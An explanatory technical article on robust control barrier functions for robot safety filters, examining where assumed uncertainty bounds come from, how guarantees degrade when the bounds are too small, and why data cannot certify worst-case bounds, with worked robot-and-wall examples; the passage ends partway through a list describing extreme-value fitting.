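# Where the uncertainty bounds in robust control barrier functions come from, and whether the guarantees hold

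## Robust barrier functions and the bounds they assume

A control barrier function is a mathematical function that engineers use to keep a machine out of dangerous states, such as a car too close to the one in front or a drone in the path of another. It assigns every state of the machine a number, which is negative if the state is unsafe and zero or positive otherwise. A controller then chooses commands that keep the number from dropping below zero. Engineers have used the method on cars, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of wheeled robots. A robust control barrier function extends the safety guarantee to machines whose behaviour the engineers know only approximately. The designer must state in advance how large the disturbances and model errors can become, and the proof of safety holds only if they stay within those bounds.

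In *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace the idea behind barrier functions to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a moving system can never leave a given set. The modern form took shape in the 2010s in work such as *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), which turned the mathematics into a small optimisation problem that a controller solves while the machine runs.

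### The safe set and the barrier condition

The state x of a machine is the list of numbers describing its present condition, typically positions and speeds. The input u is the command sent to the motors. The dynamics are the rule ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the state's rate of change, ẋ, from the state and the input. For a robot that rolls straight towards a wall and follows speed commands immediately, the state can be a single number, the distance x to the wall, and the rule is ẋ = u.

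The designer describes safety with a function h of the state. The safe set is the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. For the robot, h(x) = x works. The property to prove is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it.

Nagumo's theorem says that, for a smooth h whose slope does not vanish on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary state. This is correct but awkward to build a controller on, because it asks nothing of the controller until the last instant. The boundary is also infinitely thin, which Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give as a source of trouble for numerical methods. The barrier condition therefore spreads the demand over the whole safe set:

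ḣ ≥ −γh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h as the machine moves, and the designer chooses γ, a positive number in units of "per second". The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. If h always falls as fast as the condition permits, it shrinks like e^(−γt), halving every 0.69/γ seconds without ever reaching zero. The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh. Ames and colleagues stress that this general condition is no stricter than necessary, because for a closed and bounded safe set with a regular boundary, any controller that keeps the system inside satisfies it for some choice of that function.

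To use the condition, a controller needs a formula for how its command affects h. The chain rule gives ḣ = ⟨∇h(x), f(x, u)⟩, where ∇h is the gradient of h (the vector that points in the direction in which h grows fastest) and the angle brackets stand for the dot product.

### The safety filter

Most machines already have a controller that does the useful work, and it may come with no safety proof at all. A safety filter sits between that controller and the motors. It takes the proposed command u_nom and solves a small problem:

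find the u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to ⟨∇h(x), f(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ 0

If the proposed command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does. For many machines the input enters the dynamics linearly, so the constraint is linear in u and the problem becomes a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough to repeat at every control step. With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution can be written as a formula.

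This approach is appealing because the proof of safety concerns only the filter, so the nominal controller can be a person with a joystick or a neural network. But the filter computes with f, and nobody has the exact f of a real machine. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021) points out that the plain condition leaves out wheel slip and lost data packets, either of which can make a robot cross the boundary even when its filter works as designed.

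### The robust condition and its proof

Suppose the filter uses a model f̂, and the true dynamics differ from it by a model error ε:

ẋ = f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u)

The designer does not know ε, but assumes that its length never exceeds a number r, the assumed bound. What is the worst that such an error could do to h? It would point straight against the gradient at full length, and so lower ḣ by ‖∇h‖r. The robust barrier condition asks the model to show at least that much to spare:

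⟨∇h(x), f̂(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r

This is the form that Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, use, and their proof takes only a few lines. Along the true motion,

ḣ = ⟨∇h, f̂⟩ + ⟨∇h, ε⟩.

The robust condition limits the first term from below. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths, limits the second: ⟨∇h, ε⟩ ≥ −‖∇h‖‖ε‖. Adding the two gives

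ḣ + γh ≥ ‖∇h‖ (r − ‖ε‖).

The proof uses the assumed bound, ‖ε‖ ≤ r, only to show that the right-hand side is zero or more. It follows that ḣ + γh ≥ 0, so e^(γt)h never decreases, and h at time t is at least e^(−γt) times its starting value. A machine that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0.

The theorem also requires that the safe set be closed and bounded, that the filter's output vary continuously with the state, and that at every state some permitted input satisfy the robust condition. A designer can check these conditions on paper, since they concern the model, the function h and the limits of the motors. The inequality ‖ε‖ ≤ r, however, concerns the real machine. It need not hold for every possible state and input, because the proof uses it only at states the machine visits, but the designer has to choose r before knowing which states those will be. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues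 describe the bound as dependent on the operating regime and usually unknown.

### The numbers a designer supplies

Published robust filters require different inputs from the designer. Most of these inputs are of four kinds, each with a different role in the proof.

**A bound on the disturbance norm** limits how hard something outside the model, such as wind or a sloping floor, can push the system. In *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) state as a numbered assumption that the disturbance never exceeds some constant, at any time or anywhere in the region of operation. Their margin is this constant multiplied by the steepest slope of h anywhere, which is more cautious than using the slope at the present state. They also assume a maximum error in the state estimate and shrink the safe set to match. For example, if a robot's distance sensor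 can be wrong by up to 5 cm, the filter has to keep the measured distance above 5 cm.

Some designers supply a set of possible disturbances instead of a single number, which helps when the disturbances come mostly from one direction. Freire and colleagues' filter subtracts the worst effect that any disturbance in the set could have at the current state. If the set has corners, like a box, checking the corners is enough, and Emam and colleagues use this to keep the computation small. A set is still an assumption about how large disturbances can get, though the limit can differ by direction. The earlier *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves only that a disturbed system stays in a somewhat enlarged version of the safe set.

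**A model-error bound** is the r in the robust condition above. It has the same role in the formula as a disturbance norm, but it limits the model error ε(x, u). Unlike wind, this error depends on the state and on the controller's command. A model of a car may be accurate in gentle driving and poor in a hard swerve, so the size of the error depends on how the filter makes the car drive.

**A Lipschitz constant** limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, moving its input by 1 cm changes its output by at most 3 cm. Designers need such constants when h is itself a neural network or comes from data, because they can then test the barrier condition only at a finite number of sample states, and the proof has to cover the states in between. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) did this by testing a dense net of samples with a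 margin to spare. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give the required density for a system that moves in steps, from x to f(x) under a fixed controller. In the sign convention used here, the condition says that one step may reduce h by at most a fraction α. Suppose every sample passes with margin δ, and some state lies a distance s from the nearest sample. Moving from the sample to that state can change the value of h after the step by at most L_h·L_f·s, and the value before the step by at most L_h·s, where L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and f. The margin absorbs both changes if

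s ≤ δ / (L_h L_f + (1 − α) L_h).

With L_h = 1, L_f = 2, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.029, every state must be within 0.01 of a sample. Mulagaleti and Del Prete also show that the samples can be farther apart deep inside the safe set if the designer accepts a weaker decay condition there.

A designer who built h can work out L_h from it, but L_f describes how the machine responds, so without a trusted model it has to come from another source. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded single steps of the system instead of a model, and its first assumption is that a valid Lipschitz constant for the system is known. The constant may be too large, but the deterministic guarantee depends on its not being too small. *Neural Barriers* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant to set the width of an interval around a neural network's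 estimate of the model error. That constant is for the true model error, which the network is there to estimate.

**An RKHS norm** turns a statistical fit into a guaranteed interval, and it needs more explanation, beginning with the fit.

Gaussian-process regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements and gives an uncertainty at every point. Here the unknown function is the model error, and each measurement is a residual, the observed motion minus the model's prediction. The user first chooses a kernel k(z, z′), a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points z and z′ should resemble each other. A common choice falls off with distance along a bell curve, and *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) reviews the alternatives. Before any data arrive, the method treats the function as random,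 with average zero and correlations set by the kernel. Conditioning on the measurements then gives a mean μ(z), which is a weighted sum of the measured values, and a standard deviation σ(z), which is small near the data and grows back to its starting value far away. With the kernel and noise level fixed, σ depends only on where the measurements were taken, not on their values, so surprising measurements change μ but do not increase σ.

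The band between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ therefore applies to functions that behave as the kernel prescribes. The true model error is one fixed function, and it may not behave that way. To get a guarantee for it, the designer has to assume a limit on how large and how rough it can be, as measured by its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the collection of functions that belongs to a given kernel. Take a function made by adding copies of the kernel centred at points z₁, z₂, … and multiplied by a₁, a₂, …. Its squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs. With a kernel that peaks at 1, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2. A function that reaches the same height but varies over distances much shorter than the kernel's width has a far larger norm, because it needs tall bumps that nearly cancel. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under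 Model Uncertainty* (2021) describes the norm as a measure of how "well-behaved" a function is.

If the norm is at most B, the true function lies within βσ(z) of μ(z) at every z at once, with probability at least 1 − p. A common formula for β, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review along with tighter ones, is

β = B + R √(2(I + 1 + ln(1/p))),

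where R limits the measurement noise and I measures how much the data could reveal about the function. Take R = 0.1, I = 5 and p = 0.05. The second term comes to 0.42, so B = 2 gives β = 2.42 and B = 4 gives β = 4.42. Nearly all of the multiplier is the number that the designer put in. More data make σ smaller, but the data do not supply B.

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, build a complete filter this way. The fitted mean serves as the model and a margin proportional to βσ replaces ‖∇h‖r, so the filter is more cautious where data are scarcer. The designer supplies a norm bound for each component of the dynamics, a Lipschitz constant for h, a noise level and a limit on how fast the state can move. Capone and colleagues explain that without some assumption of this sort, it is impossible to determine how data limit the worst-case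 error. A norm bound B is hard to justify, though. A worked example in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) uses an artificial function whose norm is exactly 2 and sets the bound at 3. Deriving such a bound from engineering knowledge was then still "ongoing work".

### A robot and a wall

The robot and its wall are simple enough to work through by hand. Let x be the distance to the wall in metres, and let the dynamics be

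ẋ = u + d,

where u is the commanded speed and d is a disturbance, perhaps from a slope or a slipping wheel. Negative speeds point towards the wall. The barrier function is h = x, with γ = 1 per second, and the designer assumes that |d| never exceeds r = 0.2 m/s. The nominal controller is careless and always commands −1 m/s, straight at the wall.

The gradient of h is 1, so the robust condition reads u + x ≥ 0.2. The filter's answer is the larger of two numbers:

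u = max(−1, 0.2 − x)

The filter leaves the nominal command unchanged when the robot is more than 1.2 m from the wall. Within that distance, it slows the robot, bringing the command to zero at 0.2 m, and commands the robot to back away if it gets any closer.

If the robot starts 2 m from the wall with no disturbance, it drives at full speed for 0.8 seconds and then slows. Three seconds after it starts slowing, it is 25 cm from the wall and settling towards 20 cm. If the disturbance instead pushes it towards the wall at a constant 0.2 m/s, the full assumed limit, its motion inside 1.2 m is ẋ = (0.2 − x) − 0.2 = −x, so the distance shrinks by the same proportion every second. Three seconds after the filter starts to act, the robot is 6 cm from the wall, and it keeps getting closer without ever reaching it. Any other disturbance within the assumed limit leaves the robot at least as far from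 the wall.

The designer could assume a larger r for more safety, but the robot would become less useful. With r = 2 m/s and no actual disturbance, the filter would not let the robot come within 2 m of the wall. If the robot's top speed were 1 m/s, no available command would satisfy the condition at any distance under 1 m. Designers therefore have a reason to choose r no larger than necessary.

The theorem guarantees that the robot never reaches the wall if the disturbance d satisfies |d| ≤ 0.2, but the filter does not check this condition. It computes max(−1, 0.2 − x) from x alone, and no sensor on the robot measures d. The filter therefore runs the same way even when the disturbance exceeds the bound, so confidence in the guarantee depends on the designer's grounds for choosing 0.2.

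## What remains of the guarantee when the assumed bound is too small

Once the error exceeds the assumed bound r, even briefly, the safety theorem no longer applies. Its proof still yields the weaker result that a small excess can lower h only by a limited amount, because the filter continues to counteract the decrease.

### How far h can fall

Suppose the error can exceed the assumed bound by at most δ, so that ‖ε‖ ≤ r + δ. Wherever the filter enforces the robust condition, the proof gave

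ḣ + γh ≥ ‖∇h‖ (r − ‖ε‖).

The right-hand side can now be negative, but never below −‖∇h‖δ. If L is the steepest slope of h in the region the machine visits, then

ḣ + γh ≥ −Lδ.

Multiplying both sides by e^(γt) and integrating from time 0 gives

h(t) ≥ e^(−γt) h(0) − (Lδ/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)).

The first term is the original guarantee. The second is the loss, which starts at zero and grows towards Lδ/γ. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore keeps h above −Lδ/γ, so it stays in a larger set, enlarged in proportion to δ. The fall in h stops because, when h is negative, the robust condition requires the model's h to rise, and to rise faster the further the machine is outside the safe set. At h = −Lδ/γ, this required rise cancels the excess error.

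This argument needs more assumptions than the original theorem did. The filter has to enforce the condition outside the safe set too, at least down to h = −Lδ/γ. In that region, the slope limit L has to hold and the motors have to be able to deliver the commands the condition requires. A designer who trusts r has no reason to check any of this, since the machine is never supposed to leave the safe set.

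The enlarged set in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* is an early form of the result. It relies on a proof that if the barrier condition holds on an open region around a closed and bounded safe set, the set attracts the machine from outside. The disturbance must also be "sufficiently small", but the proposition shows only that such a limit exists and doesn't give its value.

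Kolathaya and Ames (2018) turned this into a design method in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They call a set input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance up to some limit, a larger set is forward invariant, and the larger set shrinks to the original as the disturbance goes to zero. With the linear term γh, the allowed drop in h is a function of the disturbance, divided by γ, as in Lδ/γ above. The method is still in use, for example in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

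Filters of this type usually contain no r. Let s be the steepness with which h responds to the command, and let D be the size of a disturbance that adds to the command. The filter adds a margin of s²/c, where the designer picks c. The disturbance can reduce the rate of change of h by at most sD, and s²/c − sD is never less than −cD²/4, so h stays above −cD²/(4γ). *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with D = 3 and γ = 1. The guaranteed lower limit on h is −2.25 with c = 1 and −0.225 with c = 0.1, but the smaller c also pushes the machine deep into the safe set and spoils its performance. The possible violation grows with the square of the disturbance, so if D were really 6, both figures would be four times as large.

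*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) combines the two kinds of margin as rs + qs². The linear part protects the original set fully while the disturbance stays below r. Above r, the quadratic part limits the shortfall to δ²/(4q), however steep h is. The paper states that a linear margin alone lacks "graceful degradation", which seems to contradict the inequality derived above. The results differ because of L. The paper allows the slope of h to grow without limit, in which case the shortfall sδ has no upper bound. On a bounded region with a smooth h, sδ is bounded, and the linear margin degrades gradually too.

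They also stress that a designer can build the filter without knowing any bound on the uncertainty, and needs the bound only to work out whether the original set is invariant or how large the enlarged set is. This makes the controller easier to design, but anyone deciding whether it is safe to stand near the machine needs to know the size of the enlarged set, which still depends on the unknown bound.

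### The robot in a stronger wind

In the wall example, h = x, γ and L are both 1, and r is 0.2 m/s. Suppose a steady wind actually pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.3 m/s, so δ = 0.1.

Within 1.2 m of the wall the filter commands 0.2 − x, and the motion is

ẋ = (0.2 − x) − 0.3 = −0.1 − x.

A robot that starts 1 m away follows x(t) = 1.1e^(−t) − 0.1. It reaches the wall after about 2.4 seconds, still moving at 0.1 m/s. If the wall is only a line painted on the floor, the robot crosses it and approaches a point 10 cm beyond. The degraded inequality gives exactly this curve, so no tighter guarantee is possible here.

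The true disturbance is 1.5 times the assumed bound, yet the robot hits the wall at only 0.1 m/s. Without the filter, the nominal controller and the wind together would have driven it into the wall at 1.3 m/s.

Shorter disturbances may do no harm. Suppose the robot is at rest 0.2 m from the wall, where the filter holds it in still air, when a gust starts pushing it towards the wall at 0.3 m/s. After t seconds its distance from the wall is 0.3e^(−t) − 0.1 metres, which reaches zero after about 1.1 seconds. If the gust ends before then, the robot returns to 0.2 m. A half-second gust brings it to about 0.08 m, so h never becomes negative, even though the assumption |d| ≤ 0.2 is false for the whole half-second.

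To detect that the push exceeded the assumed bound, an engineer would have to compare the robot's actual speed with its commanded speed. The recorded distances would not help much, because a push of 0.2 m/s, which is within the bound, also brings the robot to 8 cm if it lasts 0.9 seconds.

Other exceedances are even harder to notice. A push of 0.5 m/s away from the wall is more than twice the assumed bound, but it makes the robot safer. If the robot could also move sideways, a strong push parallel to the wall would leave h unchanged. A gust that strikes when the robot is 5 m away only makes it arrive sooner. In general, the error lowers h only through its component opposite to the gradient of h, and it matters only if the filter has little safety margin at that moment. A robot whose nominal controller seldom drives it toward the wall could therefore run for years without a safety violation,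 even if r is far too small.

The degraded guarantee is a worst-case bound, and the system often does better. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, give the example of a pendulum with an unmodelled torque of up to 0.75 N·m at its base. For two of their tunings, the theory guarantees only that h stays above −0.1, yet in simulation the pendulum never left the original safe set. Someone who saw only those simulations could not tell that the proof does not guarantee staying in that set.

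### When the loss has no limit

The gentle result holds only if the robot can push back as hard as the condition requires. Suppose its motors can deliver at most 0.25 m/s in either direction. With r = 0.2 the design passes its checks, because the condition requires 0.2 m/s at the wall and less further away.

Now the same steady wind of 0.3 m/s blows, and the boundary is again a line on the floor. Starting from 1 m, the robot crosses the line after about 2.7 seconds. At 5 cm past the line, the condition requires 0.25 m/s, the motors' maximum. Any further out, no permitted command satisfies it. Even if the filter then commands the maximum, the robot keeps drifting outward at 0.05 m/s. After a minute it is nearly 3 m past the line. The inequality's 10 cm limit on the overrun no longer applies, because it requires the filter's condition to be satisfied.

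If r had been set to its true value of 0.3, the designer could have found the problem on paper before anyone built the robot. The condition at the wall would then require a command of 0.3 m/s, which the motors cannot supply, whereas with r = 0.2 the same robot appears adequate. Changing γ or moving the boundary would not help, since no controller can hold a robot against a push stronger than its motors. The designer would need better motors or a sheltered room.

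The general formula shows why this can happen elsewhere. At a state x, the filter has a permitted command available exactly when

max over u of ⟨∇h(x), f̂(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

The left-hand side does not contain r, so lowering r always makes the check easier to pass, whatever the true disturbance is. If the filter repeatedly has no solution, a designer can get one by choosing a smaller r.

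Designers may also be tempted to understate sensor error. Nanayakkara and colleagues examine an earlier method, the measurement-robust barrier function, which requires a known bound on the error in the state estimate. If that bound is too large, no such function exists. A designer could then assume a smaller bound than the true one, but they point out that the method gives no guarantee in that case. In their one-dimensional example, the safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and the system starts outside it, at 1.3. Beyond a certain level of estimation error, the state grows without limit under the older filter but stays bounded under theirs.

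*Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (Li, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2026) criticises tuning a margin by trial and error and validating it only in particular scenarios. It derives an exact test for whether the margin and the input limits are compatible at a given state. The test compares the margin with the strongest permitted input and does not involve the actual disturbance, so the robot with its margin of 0.2 passes everywhere in the safe set.

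The theorem then implies that the disturbed system stays in an enlarged set, but the robot is a counterexample. For a disturbance of 0.3 m/s and this margin, the enlarged set should extend 11 cm past the line, but the motors are not strong enough beyond 5 cm. Requiring compatibility only inside the original safe set is therefore not enough. The designer would have to test the whole enlarged set, and would need to know the size of the disturbance to determine how far that set extends.

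A different approach starts from the input limits. In *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026) call it "a strong assumption for most systems" that a designer can find a safe set in which a permitted input always exists. Their method builds such a set while the machine runs, by predicting whether a simple backup controller could still bring the machine to a small region where it is known to be safe. This solves the feasibility problem if the backup controller can keep the machine in that region against every disturbance up to a known limit. For the robot with weak motors, a designer who assumed a limit of 0.2 m/s would find a backup controller that meets this requirement under that assumption.

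*Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) includes a "reciprocal-compensated" design that guarantees safety under any bounded disturbance and needs no information about it. The robot can illustrate how a reciprocal margin works in general. If the fixed margin of 0.2 is replaced with 0.01/x, the margin grows without limit as the robot nears the wall. In the steady wind of 0.3 m/s the robot now comes to rest 3 cm from the wall, and in a wind of 3 m/s it would stop at about 3 mm. It never touches the wall, because the filter commands whatever speed is necessary once the robot is close enough. This solves the problem of a wrong r only if the motors can match the disturbance, so the designer must now make an assumption about the motors instead of the wind. If the motors are limited to 0.25 m/s, the robot drifts through the wall in the 0.3 m/s wind, as before.

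Even with unlimited motors, the loss can grow if the error itself depends on the state. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

ẋ = −x + x²u,

with the safe set x ≤ 2. The command u = 0 is safe, since the state simply decays. But suppose a disturbance of 1 adds to the command when x = 2. Then ẋ = −x + x², which is already 2 at the boundary and increases from there, and the state becomes infinite after about 0.7 units of time. Kolathaya and Ames repair this with the command u = −x², which for the same disturbance guarantees x ≤ 2.25.

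If the excess error grows as the system moves further outside the safe set, no single δ describes it. Suppose the excess is δ at the boundary and grows by κ for every unit that h falls below zero. The limit on how far h can fall below zero then changes from Lδ/γ to Lδ/(γ − Lκ). For the robot with unlimited motors, κ = 0.5 per second doubles the overrun from 10 to 20 cm, and at κ = 1 the formula gives no limit. This matters particularly for models fitted to data, because engineers tend to collect data where the machine is supposed to operate, and the model may be much less accurate just outside that region.

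### What an exceedance does and does not imply

Underestimating the bound need not be disastrous. Under the conditions above, the guarantee provably weakens continuously and in proportion to the error. A filter whose bound is slightly too small is then nearly as good as one with the right bound, and usually far better than no filter.

The loss is at most Lδ/γ, where δ is the amount by which the true bound exceeds r. Calculating this limit requires a value for δ, but a designer who knew δ would have added it to r. To say that the robot will overrun by no more than 10 cm, the designer has to claim that the disturbance never exceeds 0.3 m/s, which is the same kind of claim as the original one but with a larger bound.

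A buffer has the same limitation. Suppose the designer draws the boundary 20 cm in front of the wall and keeps r = 0.2. The filter then commands 0.4 − x near the wall, where x is still the distance to the wall. It would give the same command with the boundary at the wall and r = 0.4. The buffer therefore protects against steady winds of up to 0.4 m/s if the motors are strong enough. But adding it is another way of choosing a larger r, and the designer needs the same evidence to know whether the buffer is large enough.

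The buffer lets the robot violate the constraint without hitting the wall, which would be impossible if the boundary were the wall itself. In a steady wind of 0.3 m/s, the robot crosses the boundary and h becomes negative, but the robot then settles towards a point 10 cm from the wall. In the half-second gust, it does not cross the boundary. The theorem's premise is false in both cases, so its guarantee applies to neither.

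An accident does not prove that the assumed bound r was too small, and neither does a negative h. In the wall example, h measures only the robot's distance to the wall, so the robot can hit a person who steps between them while h is still positive and every disturbance is within its bound. A filter that updates its commands too slowly can also let h become negative even when no disturbance exceeds its bound.

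*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) builds the distinction between a violation and an accident into the filter. It calls a violation "unsafe", such as one burning cell in a battery pack, and an accident a "catastrophe", such as the fire spreading to the other cells. The filter has an outer boundary that the machine should stay within and a failsafe boundary that it must not cross even after a large disturbance pushes it past the outer one. In the paper's wall example, the object should stay at 3 m or more, and the wall is at 1 m. The margin combines an ordinary barrier condition at the outer boundary with a term that grows without limit near the failsafe boundary. The wall examples leave out input limits, so the caution about weak motors applies here too.

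A record without accidents is weak evidence that r is large enough, because most exceedances may never cause an accident. A record without violations is only somewhat better evidence, since the half-second gust would not appear in it either.

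## What measurements can and cannot show about a worst-case bound

An engineer who wants better evidence than an accident record can log the residual, the observed motion minus the predicted motion, at every step. If the sensors are accurate, the residual equals the combined disturbance and model error. Three hours of driving at 100 steps a second give about a million residuals, and the engineer might choose the largest as r.

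The largest measured residual is only a lower limit on the true bound. If the robot in the wall example once records a push of 0.15 m/s, the true bound is at least 0.15 m/s, give or take the sensor noise. The record does not show how large the error would have been at a state the robot never visited, or how strong the wind will be next winter. Inferring the largest possible value from the largest measured one requires an assumption about unmeasured cases, and the available methods differ mainly in that assumption.

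### A bump between the samples

One common assumption limits how fast the error can change from one state to the next. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use it to plan motions for robots whose dynamics a neural network has learned from data. Let e be the largest error at any sample, b the greatest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample, and L a Lipschitz constant of the error. Then the error anywhere in the region is at most

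e + Lb.

In the one-dimensional illustration, e is 0.116, b is 0.363 and L is 0.192, so the bound is 0.186. The engineer can read e off the data and work out b from the positions of the samples. The engineer could also estimate L from the same data by taking the steepest slope between any two samples.

This can go badly wrong. Consider the function

f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(20πx),

sampled at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The sine is zero at all these points, so every sample lies on the straight line f = x, and the slope between any two of them is exactly 1. The true slope is 1 + π cos(20πx), which reaches about 4.14.

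Taking L = 1 makes the error bound too small. No point is more than 0.05 from a sample, so with L = 1, f would differ from the nearest sampled value by at most 0.05. But at x = 0.47, f is about 0.422, which is 0.078 below its value at the nearest sample, x = 0.5. If safety required f to be at least 0.45 everywhere between x = 0.45 and x = 1, an engineer using this bound would wrongly certify the function. The sample-density formula of Mulagaleti and Del Prete fails in the same way when its Lipschitz constants are too small.

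Doubling the number of samples does not help here, because the sine is also zero at 0.05, 0.15 and so on. Doubling it again reveals a slope of 3, which is still too low. Whatever the spacing, a narrower and steeper bump could fit between the samples. The bump would also raise the function's RKHS norm without changing any sampled value.

A regular grid can miss every bump in a function that repeats at the grid's spacing. Randomly placed samples would soon land on some of these bumps, but they can still miss a bump that occurs only once. If that bump takes up a thousandth of the region, there is about a 90% chance that 100 random samples all miss it.

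### Why no algorithm can fill the gap

Sharf (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the $\mathcal{L}_2$-gain* that choosing the samples more cleverly does not remove the problem. The $\mathcal{L}_2$-gain of a system is the largest possible ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input, and control engineers use upper bounds on it to design stable controllers. Like r, the gain is a maximum over infinitely many cases.

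The proof generalizes the bump argument. Suppose an algorithm can test a system with N inputs, choosing each one based on the earlier outputs, and must then return an upper bound on the gain. If the system's output is always zero, the algorithm receives N zeros and returns some number. A second system can have an output that is zero at exactly those N inputs and grows at rate L with the distance from the nearest one. The algorithm receives the same N zeros and returns the same number, but the second system's gain exceeds that number if L is large enough. So no algorithm can give a close upper bound for every Lipschitz system from a fixed number of samples.

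If the engineer knows L beforehand, the task becomes possible but takes many samples. Sharf shows that the number of samples needed to find an upper bound within ε of the true gain grows like (L/ε)ⁿ, where n is the dimension of the input space. When L/ε is 10, each extra dimension multiplies the number of samples by ten. Finding the gain this precisely takes about as many samples as learning an approximation of the whole system.

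The amount of data required matters for real machines. Knuth and colleagues trained their model of a simulated quadrotor, which has six states and six inputs, on nine million samples. In an even grid over those twelve dimensions, nine million samples would give fewer than four points along each axis.

Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that no one can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from noisy simulations without sampling every input, because the constant is a maximum over all inputs. The data can support a lower bound. For each candidate value, Keslin checks whether some function no steeper than that value passes close enough to the measured averages. The smallest value for which such a function exists is, with a chosen confidence, no higher than the true constant.

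Keslin proves that the method eventually rejects every value that is too low as the number of random samples grows, and suggests relaxing the confidence level so that the estimate exceeds the true constant more often. But the theorem does not establish how likely this is, so the estimate still cannot serve as an upper bound in a safety proof.

### Estimating the steepest slope

Engineers still need a number, and several estimators try to improve on the steepest slope in the data. That slope is sensitive to noise, because small measurement errors in two nearby samples can produce a huge slope. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, count only the part of a slope that noise could not have caused. If two outputs differ by 0.3, their inputs differ by 0.1, and each input and output reading can be off by 0.02,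 the raw slope is 3, but their formula gives (0.3 − 0.04)/(0.1 + 0.04), or about 1.9.

They add a theorem from learning theory. It shows that (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random samples are enough to make the estimate correct for all but a fraction ε of cases, with probability 1 − δ. They conclude from this that the estimate is probably close to the true constant. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because the theorem limits how often the true slope exceeds the estimate, not by how much. A function could be a hundred times steeper than the estimate in a region that accounts for less than 1% of the cases.

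An older remedy, due to the mathematician Strongin, multiplies the steepest observed slope by a safety factor. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) rejects it as provably unreliable and uses kernel density estimation instead. The method computes the slope between every pair of samples and treats these slopes as draws from a distribution whose upper end is the true Lipschitz constant, L. It replaces each slope with a small smooth hump and adds up the humps to estimate the density. The estimate of L is the largest slope at which this density is still above a small threshold. Because the humps spread past the steepest observed slope, the estimate usually exceeds that slope.

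On five test functions, every estimate from 100 or more samples exceeded the true constant. For cos(πx), whose steepest slope is 3.14, the estimates averaged 3.36 with 100 samples and 3.25 with 500. But this function reaches its steepest slope once per unit of length, and 100 samples put a point roughly every 0.06 units, so some were almost certain to fall on the steep parts. On the grid samples of the bumpy line, every pair has a slope of 1, so the estimated density would be a single hump around 1 whose width comes entirely from the smoothing.

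The method assumes that the function reaches its greatest steepness somewhere inside the region spanned by the data. For 1.5 sin(x), samples on both sides of zero are enough, because the slope is greatest at zero. The supporting theorem also requires the function to be twice differentiable. It shows that the steepest slope between any two samples is probably only slightly below L. Halving this shortfall takes twice as many samples in one dimension, but about 2,000 times as many in six. The shortfall also depends on how sharply the function curves at its steepest point, which the engineer does not know.

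**Extreme-value fitting**, the method of Knuth and colleagues, borrows from the statistics of floods and other record events. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of samples and keep only the steepest slope in the batch.
2. Repeat this for many batches, to get a list of maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This is a distribution with a finite upper end, and the fitted end is the estimate of L.
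4. Test whether the list is compatible with the fitted distribution, and stop if it is not.
5. Add a margin for the uncertainty of the fit, chosen so that the total exceeds the true L with a probability such as 97.5%.

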